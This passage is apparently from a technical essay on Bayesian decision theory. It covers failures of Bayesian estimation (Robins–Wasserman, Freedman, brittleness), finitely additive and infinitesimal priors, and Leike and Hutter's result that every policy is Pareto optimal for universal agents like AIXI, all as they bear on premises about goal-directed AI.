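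The two scenarios look the same to anyone who ignores g. In both, each person is tested with probability 1/2. In the second scenario, a person is tested and positive with probability (9/16 + 1/16)/2 = 5/16, so 5/8 of the tests are positive, as in the first. Comparing neighbours does not help, because almost no cell contains two people. But the average of f is 5/8 in the first scenario and 1/2 in the second, so a rule that ignores g must have a root-mean-square error of at least 1/16, or 0.0625, in one of them. That is about twice the Horvitz–Thompson bound, and it does not shrink as the sample grows if the cells shrink too. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate has a standard error of about 0.01 in both scenarios, which is small enough to tell them apart easily.

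According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Ritov concluded that the problem affects every method that obeys the likelihood principle, by which conclusions may depend on the data only through the likelihood. No such method is *uniformly consistent* here, meaning that no sample size is large enough to ensure a small error for all f and g at once. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) points out that the proof constructs a new adversarial case, with smaller cells, for each sample size. A rule that ignores g might therefore succeed eventually for one fixed pair of functions, but the agency cannot tell whether its 10,000 people are enough.

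The error can be much larger than 1/16. Suppose half the population has f = 0.9 and g = 0.9, and the other half has f = 0.1 and g = 0.1, so the true share is 0.5. About 5,000 people take the test, and 82% of the results are positive. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, shows that a Bayesian who treats f as unrelated to g will give an estimate close to the share of positive results, here 0.82. The posterior standard deviation would be about 0.005, even though the estimate is off by 0.32. If f is in fact unrelated to g, the same estimate is slightly more precise than Horvitz–Thompson.

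### Can a Bayesian fix it?

The economist Christopher Sims, the Nobel laureate in Robins and Wasserman's title, proposed two remedies. One is to assume that f is smooth, so that each test gives information about people with similar covariates. Robins and Wasserman accept this when there are few covariates. But with 100,000 covariates and 1,000 people, they reply, no two people are similar enough for this to help unless f is extremely smooth, and assuming that much smoothness introduces a large bias. The other remedy is to discard the original data, keep only each person's contribution to the Horvitz–Thompson total, and model those contributions. This works, although it is odd for a Bayesian to discard data.

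A Bayesian can also choose a prior in which f depends on g. Ritov and colleagues construct one for a population with a long but finite list of covariate values. It gives each f(x) a distribution with mean

p(x) = e^(τ/g(x)) / (1 + e^(τ/g(x))),

where τ is a single unknown number. The best-fitting τ makes the errors of the tested people, each divided by g(x), add up to zero. The Bayes estimate therefore comes out close to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The same prior does badly on other questions, such as the share with the condition among people whose testing probability was high, where its estimate can stay wrong however large the sample.

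Robins and Wasserman call this kind of construction "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone should use it when the simple estimate is available. They object that the prior does not express anybody's opinion. If the agency's designer has already shared everything they know about the condition, learning g should not change anyone's view of f.

When g takes only a few values, the Bayesian can use a less contrived prior that groups people with the same g and gives each group its own unknown average. In the example with two halves, this gives estimates of about 0.9 and 0.1 and a total of about 0.5. Ritov attributes the idea to Ghosh and agrees that it reproduces Horvitz–Thompson. He objects that the prior assumes nothing about how f depends on g, whereas an honest Bayesian might expect a weak dependence at most. That objection matters if a prior must state sincere beliefs, but much less if the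 aim is a good answer, and grouping by testing probability seems an ordinary precaution when one knows that the tests were not spread evenly. A separate problem is that the groups become too small to be useful when g varies continuously.

Harmeling and Toussaint defended the natural prior differently, arguing that f and g are very unlikely to be correlated by accident if they have unrelated causes. Ritov and colleagues replied that unrelated functions often are correlated. For example, two independent random walks usually have a correlation far from zero, however long they run, because each tends to drift in one direction for long stretches.

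They demonstrate this with two unrelated pictures that came with a software package, one of a simulated jet of fluid and one of a human spine. They added noise to the jet picture and tried to estimate a weighted sum of its original pixels, using the spine picture as the weights. A Bayes estimate of the jet picture had a mean squared error about 65% lower than the noisy version. But the weighted sum computed from this estimate had a typical error of 19.01, compared with 1.04 for the sum computed from the noisy picture. The Bayes estimate had pulled every pixel a little towards the overall average. These small biases did not cancel in the sum, although the prior implied that they would.

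The dispute is still open. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) maintains that a truly committed subjective Bayesian can solve the problem by looking at it in the right way. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* is by a once self-described "hardcore Bayesian" who had dismissed similar results as mathematical pathologies but could not find a way to ignore this one. Ritov's 2025 paper repeats the case against Bayesian methods with seven examples, but concedes that a good Bayes procedure exists in most of them. Applied work has moved towards using the probability of seeing each outcome. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) adjusts posterior draws with a separate estimate of these probabilities, and notes that they could be given their own prior.

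### A costly prior, but no counterexample

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is dominated, so it is not an example of an undominated rule that no Bayesian could use. Suppose f is 0.99 and g is 0.1 everywhere. The agency then expects 990 positive results, but about 36% of the time it will get more than 1,000, which makes the estimated share exceed 1. Replacing every estimate above 1 with 1 always brings it closer to the truth. Robins and Wasserman also point out that the estimate makes no use of the covariates except through g, and that it can be very inefficient.

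In fact, every undominated rule for the agency's problem is Bayes, so premise 2 of the forecast is exactly true here. This follows from Duanmu and Roy's theorem, which applies because, under the looser notion of closeness, the set of possible functions f is compact and the risks are continuous. The risks are continuous because two functions with nearly the same averages over all regions give nearly the same target and nearly the same averages of the data probabilities. The target is itself an average of f. With continuous covariates, no two people have the same x, so the probability of any data set is a product of terms that each involve f at a different point, and averages of such products are nearly the same for the two functions.

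Ritov and colleagues also prove a result about guarantees. Suppose the loss is bounded and changes gradually with the state, and finitely many states approximate all the others. Then some prior leads to a rule whose worst-case risk is as close as one likes to the lowest possible. The proof applies the finite complete class theorem to the approximating states. They say that these conditions essentially hold in their examples, once one restricts the agency's problem to a compact set of functions. So some Bayesian can match the Horvitz–Thompson guarantee or come arbitrarily close to it. By the two-scenario argument, that Bayesian's prior must make f and g dependent.

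### Does a Bayesian learn the truth?

A larger sample would not have helped the Bayesian who estimated 0.82. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this kind of failure has probability zero under the Bayesian's own prior. Schwartz (1965) states Doob's theorem in *On Bayes Procedures*: under weak technical conditions, for any prior, the Bayes estimates converge to the true state, except possibly for a set of states to which the prior gives probability zero. She extended the result from estimates to a large class of decisions.

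In a related result, Ritov and colleagues show that if some estimator is accurate in every state, the posterior is mostly close to the truth when the truth really comes from the prior. Suppose the estimator comes within ε of the truth at least 95% of the time in every state. Suppose we then draw a state from the prior, generate data from it, and draw a second state from the posterior. Given the data, the two states have the same distribution, so the estimator is also within ε of the second state at least 95% of the time. It is therefore within ε of both states at least 90% of the time, which puts them within 2ε of each other.

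That condition is much more demanding for functions than for single numbers. Ritov and colleagues use a common type of prior in which k coordinates are normal with mean zero and a shared unknown spread. They consider lists of coordinates with slightly fewer extreme values than a normal distribution produces (the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean is less than 2.5 times the square of the variance, where normal coordinates would give about 3). The prior gives such lists a probability of 0.82 when k is 5, 0.27 when k is 50 and 0.0025 when k is 500, so people who choose it for convenience almost rule them out at large k without meaning to.

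Schwartz gives an example of an exceptional state. The state is a number from 1 up to, but not including, 2. In state 1 the readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and in any other state θ they are spread evenly from 0 to 2/θ. If the true state is 1, an agent with an even prior will estimate it as about 1.98 after 100 readings, and its estimate will approach 2 in the long run. If the agent gives half its prior to state 1 exactly, its posterior probability for that state is 98% after 100 readings. The first agent's mistake is harmless for forecasting, since in states close to 2 the readings are spread almost exactly as in state 1.

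David Freedman showed in 1963 that worse can happen. If each observation has finitely many possible values, a Bayesian with a full-support prior learns the true distribution. With infinitely many possible values, full support doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose a device reports a positive whole number each time. Let P be the distribution of the number of tosses a fair coin needs to show heads, and let Q be the same for a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads. For each k, let Pₖ be P with all reports above k ruled out. As k grows, Pₖ comes arbitrarily close to P.

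Suppose the agent gives half its prior to Q and divides the other half among the Pₖ in proportion to e^(−4ᵏ). It gives P no weight, but it gives some to every region around P. If P is true, the largest of 100 reports will typically be about 7, which rules out P₁ to P₆. The remaining Pₖ had a combined prior weight below e^(−16,000), while Q fits the data worse than P by a factor of only about e^29. The agent therefore becomes practically certain of Q, even though the reports average 2 and Q implies an average of 4. More data don't help because, on a log scale, the evidence against Q grows in proportion to the number of reports, while the prior penalty on the remaining Pₖ grows roughly with the square of that number.

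This agent's rule is nevertheless admissible. Suppose its task is to say whether the device follows Q, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer. The set of states is compact, the risks are continuous and the prior has full support, so no other rule dominates the Bayes rule at any sample size. Checking whether the average report is above or below 3 would almost always give the right answer under both P and Q. But this check would sometimes be wrong under Q, where the agent almost never is, so it does not dominate the agent's rule. An agent can therefore follow an admissible Bayes rule and still fail to learn something that a very simple rule gets right.

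In 1965 Freedman went further and showed that, when observations have infinitely many possible values, the pairs of truth and prior for which the Bayesian learns form a meagre set, meaning that they are rare in a topological sense. This does not contradict Doob, because a meagre set can have probability one. Ritov and colleagues call this sense of rarity very weak, and we can infer little from it about the priors people actually use.

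In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found a case that is more worrying because its prior is standard. Each reading is an unknown location plus an error drawn from an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior for that distribution is a Dirichlet process centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The posterior for the location then behaves roughly as if the errors were Cauchy. Suppose the true location is 0 and the errors cluster tightly around −2 and 2. The Cauchy distribution fits such data best when its centre is at √3 or −√3 (about ±1.73). As data accumulate, the posterior swings between these two wrong values, while the plain average of the readings converges to 0.

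The standard condition for avoiding such failures is also named after Schwartz. The prior must give positive weight to the set of states within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small, and there must be tests that reliably distinguish the truth from all states that are not close to it. In the example with the device, the divergence from P to every Pₖ is infinite, because P sometimes produces reports that Pₖ rules out, so the prior's full support is not the kind the condition requires.

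Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh, Aad van der Vaart and others later studied how fast the posterior converges to the truth. Roughly, it gets within ε of the truth after n observations if the prior puts a weight of at least e^(−Cnε²), for some constant C, on the states within ε of the truth, and if the set of plausible states is not too complex. Many standard priors meet these conditions, and their posteriors converge about as fast as any method can. But even the best possible rate gets slower as the number of covariates grows. For a function of d covariates with a limited slope, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)). With 10,000 observations, that factor is 0.046 for one covariate and 0.46 for ten, which is why smoothness helps so little in Robins and Wasserman's version of the survey.

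### Small changes to the prior

In 2015 Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan proved that Bayesian conclusions about continuous quantities can be *brittle*. For any prior and model, an arbitrarily small change can lead to almost any conclusion from the same data, if the data are precise enough. They measured these changes by total variation, the largest difference a change makes to the probability of any event. The result also holds for priors that agree on any finite number of averages.

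In the simplest form of the effect, an agent takes one reading and records it to ten decimal places. Suppose that in every state the readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so whatever digits the agent sees had a probability of one in ten billion. Now suppose we move a millionth of the prior to a new state in which the quantity of interest has some absurd value and the instrument always produces exactly those digits. The reading is ten billion times more likely in the new state than in the others, so the posterior favours the new state by 10,000 to 1.

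One objection is that nobody could have written down this change before seeing the data, and a change fixed in advance rarely matters. When two priors differ by one part in a million in total variation, their posteriors differ by at most two parts in a million on average over the data that the first prior predicts. Another objection is that total variation is too loose a measure of closeness. If the weights that two priors give to any region differ by at most 1% in relative terms, the weights that their posteriors give differ by at most slightly more than 2%, whatever the data.

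The second standard, however, is hard to meet in high dimensions. Ritov compares two priors for a long list of unknowns. Each unknown is normal with variance 1 under both priors, but its mean is 0 under one and 0.002 under the other. Hardly anyone could say which prior describes their opinion better. Yet with 25 million unknowns, the overall averages under the two priors are ten standard errors apart, so each prior gives almost no weight to the lists that are typical under the other. The brittleness theorem is therefore a fair warning to anyone who must write down a prior for a complicated problem. It does not show that a particular Bayesian will go wrong, and it has no bearing on whether undominated rules are Bayes.

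### What this does to premise 2

The survey example does not undermine Premise 2. In other nonparametric problems, the standard theorems no longer prove the premise because their conditions fail, and it may or may not be true. A forecaster can often restore it by considering only functions that are not too rough, or settle for a weaker version that also allows limits of Bayes rules.

The meaning of the prior changes more. The prior that justifies a good rule for the survey depends on the testing probabilities, which have nothing to do with who has the condition. Ritov argues that this is typical, because the prior in Wald's theorem comes from the loss function and the rule, and need not resemble anything the agent believes about the world. On his reading, the theorem shows only that software limited to Bayes procedures could still solve most statistical problems.

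He adds that different questions about the same function may need different priors. In the example with the pictures, the best answers came from cleaning the jet for one purpose and leaving it noisy for the other, and no single prior supports both. An agent that answers this way can end up with a dominated combination of answers, like the buyer of tickets on both heads and tails. For example, if it estimates two quantities as 1 and 1 and their sum as 2.3, changing the estimates to 1.1, 1.1 and 2.2 lowers the total squared error by 0.03 whatever the true values are. Under premises 1 and 2, an AI therefore has to base all its answers on one prior, which will lead to poor answers to some questions. For signals buried in noise, Ritov and colleagues prove that every prior confined to the possible signals leads to poor estimates of some weighted sum, although a simple unbiased method estimates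 each such sum well.

An AI could therefore satisfy premise 2 with a prior that reflects the design of its task, or with one that leaves it certain of something false. A forecaster who knows only that the AI is Bayes for some prior cannot tell either kind of AI from a well-informed one.

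## Can a wider notion of prior restore the link?

Some undominated rules are not Bayes because no ordinary prior is flat enough, or close enough to a missing end point, to justify them. Several theorems account for these rules by allowing more kinds of prior. The most general theorem covers every undominated rule, whether the unknown is bounded, unbounded or a whole function, as long as the agent can randomize. But an agent with one of these wider priors can differ from an ordinary Bayesian in how it learns and what it will trade.

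### Priors that add up only finitely

Ordinary priors are *countably additive*. If we split the possibilities into an infinite sequence of pieces, the probabilities of the pieces add up to the probability of the whole. A *finitely additive* prior needs to satisfy this only for finitely many pieces. For example, it can spread belief evenly over the positive whole numbers by giving each number a probability of 0, the even numbers 1/2, and all the numbers together 1.

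Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, thought that rationality required no more than finite additivity. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) explains his test, under which an agent's betting prices are coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss of at least some fixed positive amount. Coherent prices are expectations under some finitely additive probability.

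Heath and Sudderth (1978), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, extended the idea to decision rules. Suppose the loss is bounded and the set of rules is convex, meaning that it includes every lottery over its members. Then a rule is extended admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some finitely additive prior. The proof uses a separating plane, as in Wald's compact case, but without compactness and continuity the plane may correspond to a prior that is only finitely additive.

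In the coin example, the agent estimates the chance of heads, θ, after one toss, where θ is above zero and the loss is squared error. Always answering zero is undominated, but no ordinary prior justifies it. A finitely additive prior can justify it by giving probability 1 to every interval from 0 to ε, however small ε is. The rule's risk is θ², which averages to zero under this prior, so no other rule can do better.

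The same prior also justifies dominated rules. Suppose the agent answers 0 after tails and, after heads, answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. Answering 1/2 after heads would lower its risk by θ/4 in every state, so its rule is dominated. But θ/4 also averages to zero under this prior, so both rules are Bayes.

*Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) gives a finitely additive condition that does exclude dominated rules. It applies when risks are bounded, the set of rules is compact, and the risk in each state varies continuously with the rule. A rule is then admissible if and only if, for every state and every ε > 0, there is a finitely additive prior that gives that state a positive probability p and under which the rule's average risk is within εp of the lowest possible. The prior may depend on the state and on ε. The paper's introduction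 describes this more loosely as being Bayes under a finitely additive prior, but the lottery between 0 and 1 shows that a dominated rule can meet that looser description.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Heath and Sudderth's equivalence does not cover estimating a normal mean under squared error, because squared error is unbounded on the whole number line. Duanmu and Roy cover this case by enlarging the number system. An *infinitesimal* is a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. No ordinary number is like this, but in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed how to extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitesimals without contradiction. One divided by an infinitesimal is an infinite number, and the usual rules of arithmetic apply to both.

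Under the *transfer principle*, any true statement about ordinary objects that can be written in a certain formal language is also true of their counterparts in the enlarged system. For example, every finite list of numbers has a largest member. The counterpart of a finite list is a *hyperfinite* list, whose length may be an infinite whole number, so it too has a largest member. A hyperfinite list can contain every ordinary real number, and the theorems about finite lists still apply to it.

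Duanmu and Roy prove that a rule is extended admissible exactly when, for some prior in the enlarged system, its average risk is at most an infinitesimal above that of any other ordinary rule. Their proof applies the plane argument to a hyperfinite list of states that includes all the ordinary ones, and it doesn't require compactness, continuity or bounded loss. When risks are bounded, Heath and Sudderth's result follows by rounding each probability to the nearest ordinary number. Infinitely many infinitesimal probabilities can add up to 1 even though each rounds to zero, so the rounded prior may be only finitely additive.

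Suppose an agent reports its reading X of a normal mean θ, and the prior on θ is spread evenly from −K to K. When K is a large ordinary number, the average risk of reporting X is about 0.9/K above the lowest possible, or 0.0009 for K = 1,000. By the transfer principle, the excess is infinitesimal when K is infinite. Reporting X is therefore Bayes in Duanmu and Roy's sense, for a prior whose total is 1. After a reading of 10, the agent's posterior is normal with mean 10 and variance 1, up to infinitesimal differences.

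With three or more unknown means, reporting the readings also passes this test, although another rule dominates it. To prove that a rule is undominated, Duanmu and Roy compare its excess risk with the prior probability of each ordinary region of states. If risks are continuous and the excess is an infinitesimal fraction of every such probability, the rule is undominated. This is Blyth's method with one infinitely wide prior instead of a sequence of ever wider ones.

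The method needs a suitable prior. For one mean, a normal prior with infinite variance passes the test because, as in Blyth's proof, the excess shrinks faster than the probability of any interval as the variance grows. The even prior fails because both quantities are proportional to 1/K. For two means, reporting the readings is also admissible, but a normal prior does not show this because the two quantities again shrink at the same rate.

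Duanmu and Roy also apply infinitesimals to a nonparametric problem. An agent sees n readings from an unknown distribution and must estimate, for every number t, the chance that a reading is at most t. The natural rule is to report the fraction of the readings that are at most t. A Bayesian with a Dirichlet process prior reports

(a · F₀(t) + n · observed fraction)/(a + n),

where F₀ is a prior guess and a is the number of readings that the guess is worth. Michael Cohen and Lynn Kuo had considered using such priors to prove the natural rule admissible, but met technical obstacles. Duanmu and Roy make the guess worth an infinitesimal part of one reading and, with a careful choice of a and F₀, complete the proof.

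### A prior for every undominated rule

The main theorem of Duanmu and colleagues shows that if the set of rules is convex, every admissible rule has a prior in the enlarged system that gives each ordinary state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. Under that prior, no ordinary rule has a lower average risk than the admissible rule. Conversely, any rule with such a prior is admissible, for the same reason as with full-support priors in the finite case.

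The disc from the finite case shows what the theorem adds. The point (0, 1), whose coordinates are its losses in the two states, is undominated, but no ordinary prior that gives the second state positive weight makes it the best choice. With weights 1 and an infinitesimal ε, its weighted loss is ε. Every other ordinary point has a positive ordinary number as its first coordinate, so its weighted loss is greater than ε, and (0, 1) is the best ordinary point. A point with an infinitesimal first coordinate could be slightly better, which is why the theorem compares a rule only with ordinary rules.

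The proof starts with finitely many rivals. Suppose no mixture of them has the same risks as the admissible rule. Each mixture then does worse than the rule in at least one state. A small change in the mixing probabilities changes the risk in that state only slightly, so nearby mixtures do worse there too. Since the possible mixing probabilities form a compact set, there is a finite set of states such that every mixture does worse than the rule in at least one of them. By the finite theorem, there is then an ordinary prior that is positive on each of those states and makes the admissible rule the best of the group.

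For example, suppose the only alternative to reporting X is reporting 0.99X, which has a risk of 0.9801 + 0.0001θ². At θ = 20 or −20 this is 1.0201, while the risk of reporting X is always 1, so X has the lower average risk under a prior that divides its weight between these two states. But under the same prior, X does not have a lower average risk than 0.999X, whose risk exceeds 1 only when θ is more than about 45 from zero. As the alternatives get closer to X, the prior has to spread out further.

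The last step handles all the rivals together. One hyperfinite list can contain every ordinary rule, and another can contain every ordinary state. By transfer, the result for finite lists also applies to these lists and gives a single prior that works against every ordinary rival. The proof shows that this prior exists but not how to calculate it.

In some problems an explicit infinitesimal prior is available. Suppose two instruments of unknown precision each measure the same quantity several times. The Graybill–Deal estimate averages their mean readings, with weights inversely proportional to their estimated variances. Duanmu and colleagues prove that it is admissible among unbiased estimates that choose the weights from the two estimated variances alone, which settles a question raised in a 1982 paper. One prior they use has an infinitesimal scale β. Under this prior, the excess risk is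 at most proportional to β, while each region of ordinary variances has a probability at least proportional to √β, so the excess is an infinitesimal fraction of the probability.

### What the theorem still assumes

The theorem's most important condition is that the set of rules is convex. The earlier choice among payoffs of (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) doesn't meet this condition without a coin to toss. The safe option (2, 2) is undominated, but it isn't Bayes even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed, because one of the other options has a higher expected payoff whatever the probabilities are.

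Every rule must also have finite risk in each state. The loss must be bounded below, and the priors considered must give finite average risks. The theorem takes the loss, the possible states and the probabilities of the data as given.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an undominated rule exists. If an agent must pick a number above 0 and lose that amount, every choice is dominated. *What Finite Additivity Can Add to Decision Theory* proves that every problem with a loss bounded below has a *minimax* rule, one with the lowest possible worst-case risk, and a prior for which all minimax rules are Bayes. In the number problem, a minimax rule exists only if the agent's lotteries can be finitely additive too. A lottery that gives probability 1 to every interval from 0 to ε, however small ε is, has an expected loss of zero. Every number the agent could pick gives a loss above zero, so the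 agent prefers the lottery to each of its possible outcomes.

### A belief that every observation contradicts

Finitely additive beliefs can have a similar fault, because they can fail to be *conglomerable*. A probability is conglomerable if, whenever we divide the possibilities into cells, the overall probability of an event lies between its lowest and highest probabilities conditional on the cells. So an agent that will assign an event probability 1 whichever cell it learns is true should assign it probability 1 now.

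Schervish and colleagues illustrate the failure with an example from Lester Dubins. An agent gives a hypothesis F a probability of 1/2 and is about to see a positive whole number. If F is true, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If F is false, the agent spreads its belief evenly over all the positive whole numbers, so each has a probability of zero. Suppose the number is 7. The joint probability of 7 and F is 1/256, and that of 7 and not-F is zero, so the agent becomes certain of F. It would become certain of F after seeing any other number too.

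This agent can lose money with just two trades. It considers 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if F is true, so it sells one. After seeing the number, it considers $1 a fair price and buys the ticket back. It has lost 50 cents, whatever the number was and whether or not F is true.

The agent's forecasts are also dominated. Suppose the penalty for each forecast is its squared error. The agent forecasts 0.5 before seeing the number and 1 afterwards, so its total penalty is 0.25 if F is true and 1.25 if F is false. A rival that forecasts 0.75 both times has total penalties of 0.125 and 1.125, which are lower by 0.125 in every state. The rival's forecasts also come from an ordinary, countably additive probability.

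This is an instance of a general theorem. Schervish and colleagues prove that if an agent's conditional probabilities are not conglomerable for some infinite sequence of cells, and the penalties are sufficiently alike from cell to cell, then some set of the agent's forecasts is dominated by a fixed margin. In the example, the second condition fails if the penalty for the forecast made after the number j shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ʲ, and then no rival wins by a fixed margin in every state. The theorem applies widely because every probability that is finitely but not countably additive fails conglomerability for some such sequence.

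Forecasts that do not depend on an observation behave differently. An agent with an even prior over the whole numbers gives each number a probability of zero, so for each number it would consider it fair to give away a ticket that pays $1 if that number is the true one. Giving away finitely many tickets might cost it nothing, but if it gives away all of them, it is sure to lose $1. Yet no rival set of forecasts does better than forecasting zero for every number, whichever number is true. Suppose a rival gives each of the first ten numbers a probability of 1/10 and the rest zero. Its total squared error is 0.9 if the true number is among the first ten and 1.1 otherwise, compared with 1 for the agent in either case. Unlike a bettor, who can decline to bet, a forecaster must announce something.

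In Dubins's example, the agent makes only two trades, although it must be willing to make the second whichever number comes up. So one can't dismiss the example because nobody can make infinitely many bets, as one could with the infinite set of gifts.

### Planning and updating

The sure loss does not contradict Heath and Sudderth, because their theorem is about complete plans, judged before the number is seen. At that point the agent values the ticket at 50 cents, so a plan to pay $1 for it after every possible number has an expected loss of 50 cents. An agent that chose the best plan and kept to it would not buy the ticket back, but one that updated its beliefs and then chose again would. For ordinary priors, the two procedures give the same choices under mild conditions, but Duanmu and Roy note that they can differ for finitely additive priors.

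Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, defends finite additivity and accepts this consequence. He concludes that agents with such beliefs must give up, as a general rule, conditionalization, which means updating by conditioning on what one learns. That is a large concession, since many people would describe a Bayesian as someone who updates this way.

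Infinitesimal priors fare better, at least formally. In Dubins's example, suppose that if F is false, the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to K. After seeing j, the agent's probability for F is then

1/(1 + 2ʲ/K).

With K equal to a million, the agent's probability for F is 99.997% after a 5, about 49% after a 20 and under 0.1% after a 30. The agent does not expect to become certain of F, because it gives a probability of about one half to large numbers, which are evidence against F. The same is true when K is infinite, but the numbers that are evidence against F are then infinite too. If the device can show only finite numbers, the agent gives a probability of about one half to observations that cannot occur, and every observation that can occur makes it almost certain of F. The infinitely wide priors for the normal mean have the same defect, since they make it almost certain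 that θ is infinite.

### Priors in order of priority

In 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave axioms for a related device, *lexicographic probabilities*, which are ordered lists of priors. The agent compares options by their expected utility under the first prior, uses the second only to break ties, and so on down the list. With finitely many states, a lexicographic agent makes the same choices among ordinary options as one that gives the first prior a weight of 1, the second an infinitesimal weight ε, the third ε² and so on. Pareto optimal outcomes can be described in a similar way, with successive sets of weights in place of the ordered list of priors.

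This way of choosing protects against dominated options but changes little else. Suppose an agent gives urn 2 an infinitesimal probability. It will answer "urn 2" if it sees a yellow ball, which only urn 2 contains. But it would not pay a cent to avoid losing a billion dollars if the ball came from urn 2, because an infinitesimal fraction of a billion dollars is less than a cent.

Suppose the agent initially gives urn 2 an infinitesimal chance, and red balls are four times as common in urn 2 as in urn 1. If the agent draws a thousand red balls in a row from the same urn, replacing the ball each time, the odds of urn 2 are multiplied by 4¹⁰⁰⁰. They are still infinitesimal, so the agent remains practically certain of urn 1. An ordinary Bayesian who initially gave urn 2 a one-in-a-million chance would think it more likely than not after ten red balls.

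### Is such an agent a Bayesian?

One argument for calling an infinitesimal prior a prior is that an agent with one still minimizes the average of a single loss under a single set of probabilities. By transfer, those probabilities obey the usual laws, including Bayes's theorem. Duanmu and colleagues deny that they have merely weakened the notion of a prior, as someone who uses improper priors does. They keep the definition but allow the probabilities to be infinitesimal. The finite step in their proof is also reassuring for a forecaster, because it shows that an undominated policy is exactly Bayes, for an ordinary prior on finitely many states, against any finite set of alternatives that an adviser could name.

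However, that ordinary prior may change when the adviser adds another alternative, so an observer who inferred it from some of an AI's choices could not rely on it to predict the rest. The infinitesimal prior does not change, but it may concentrate on impossible states or ignore a thousand red balls. When the agent can randomize, a policy has such a prior exactly when it is undominated, so an observer who learns that the policy is Bayes in this sense learns only that it is undominated.

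The forecast's second premise, that every undominated policy is Bayes, requires only that some prior justify the policy. Infinitesimal priors meet this requirement for an AI that can randomize and has a fixed loss with finite risks, so unbounded and infinite-dimensional problems are not a serious obstacle to the premise. But the third premise, that an AI with a Bayes policy is a goal-directed maximizer, becomes harder to defend. It must now cover agents whose beliefs on some questions cannot be changed by any ordinary amount of evidence, and who would accept any finite loss in some states to avoid a tiny one in others. If the prior is only finitely additive, the third premise must also cover agents that avoid a sure loss only by keeping to plans they would abandon if they acted on their updated beliefs.

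## Does being undominated tell us how an agent will behave?

In the urn problem, four of the eight plans without lotteries were dominated, so an observer who learned that an agent's rule was undominated could rule out those four. Dominance excluded this many because the problem had only two states and fixed the loss from each answer in both, and it excludes less when a problem has more states.

The rule "urn 1 on blue and green" dominates the rule "urn 1 on red and green". Suppose we add a state in which the ball is always red and the agent loses 10 unless it answers "urn 1". The first rule loses 10 in that state and the second loses nothing, so the first no longer dominates the second. If we add six such states, one for each pairing of a colour with a winning answer, no rule dominates any other. This is because any two different rules treat some colour differently, and each does better than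 the other in one of the two new states for that colour. The same is true of rules that use lotteries.

The finite theorem implies that each of these rules is also Bayes for a full-support prior. Answering "urn 1" only on red was the worst of the eight rules by most measures, but it is now the best choice for an agent that assigns probability 5% to each urn, 25% to each of the three new states in which the rule wins, and 5% to each of the other three new states.

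The new states are contrived, and anyone who knew how the game worked would leave them out. But an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't know that, so a theory of agents that can cope with any world has to include states like these.

### An agent for every computable world

The best-known theory of this kind is about AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize its total reward, usually with less weight on later rewards. It doesn't know its *environment*, the way that observations and rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. In this problem, environments are the states and policies are the decision rules.

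AIXI's prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every environment, random or not, that a computer program could simulate. An environment whose shortest program is n bits long gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler environments get more weight. A prior that gives every computable environment some weight is called a *universal prior*. There are many universal priors, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

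No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers still use it as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and calls it theoretically well understood.

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved that a Bayesian agent of this kind is Pareto optimal, or undominated. The proof is the same as for full-support priors in the finite case, and it requires no conditions on the set of environments. Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and having this property seemed to count in AIXI's favour.

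### Every policy is undominated

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the set of environments includes all the computable ones. This applies to AIXI and also to an agent that does nothing.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and a lifetime of 1,000 steps, and it presses the left button at every step. A more sensible agent also starts with the left button, but switches permanently to the right one if the first 100 presses earn nothing. In an environment where only the right button gives a reward, at one point per press, the second agent earns 900 points and the first earns none.

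But in another environment, both buttons give a reward of 0 for the first 100 steps, and the 101st press determines the reward at every step from then on, which is 1 if the agent presses the left button and 0 if it presses the right. The stubborn agent gets a total of 900 in this environment and the rival gets 0, so the rival does not dominate the stubborn agent.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" and show in their proof how to construct one against any rival policy. If a rival does better than a policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history that both can reach. The buddy environment repeats the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes the original policy's next move and 0 forever if it makes any other. The policy may need a different buddy environment against a different rival.

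A program for the buddy environment has to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. The environment also needs only finitely many internal states, so it doesn't help to restrict the problem to worlds with finitely many states, some of them hidden from the agent. Policies that use lotteries are all undominated too.

The buddy environment may be absurdly unlikely, but dominance doesn't depend on how likely an environment is. This appealed to people who wanted an argument for Bayesian reasoning that didn't presuppose probabilities. But it also means that dominance doesn't rule out any behavior when the set of possible worlds is rich enough.

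### The dogmatic prior

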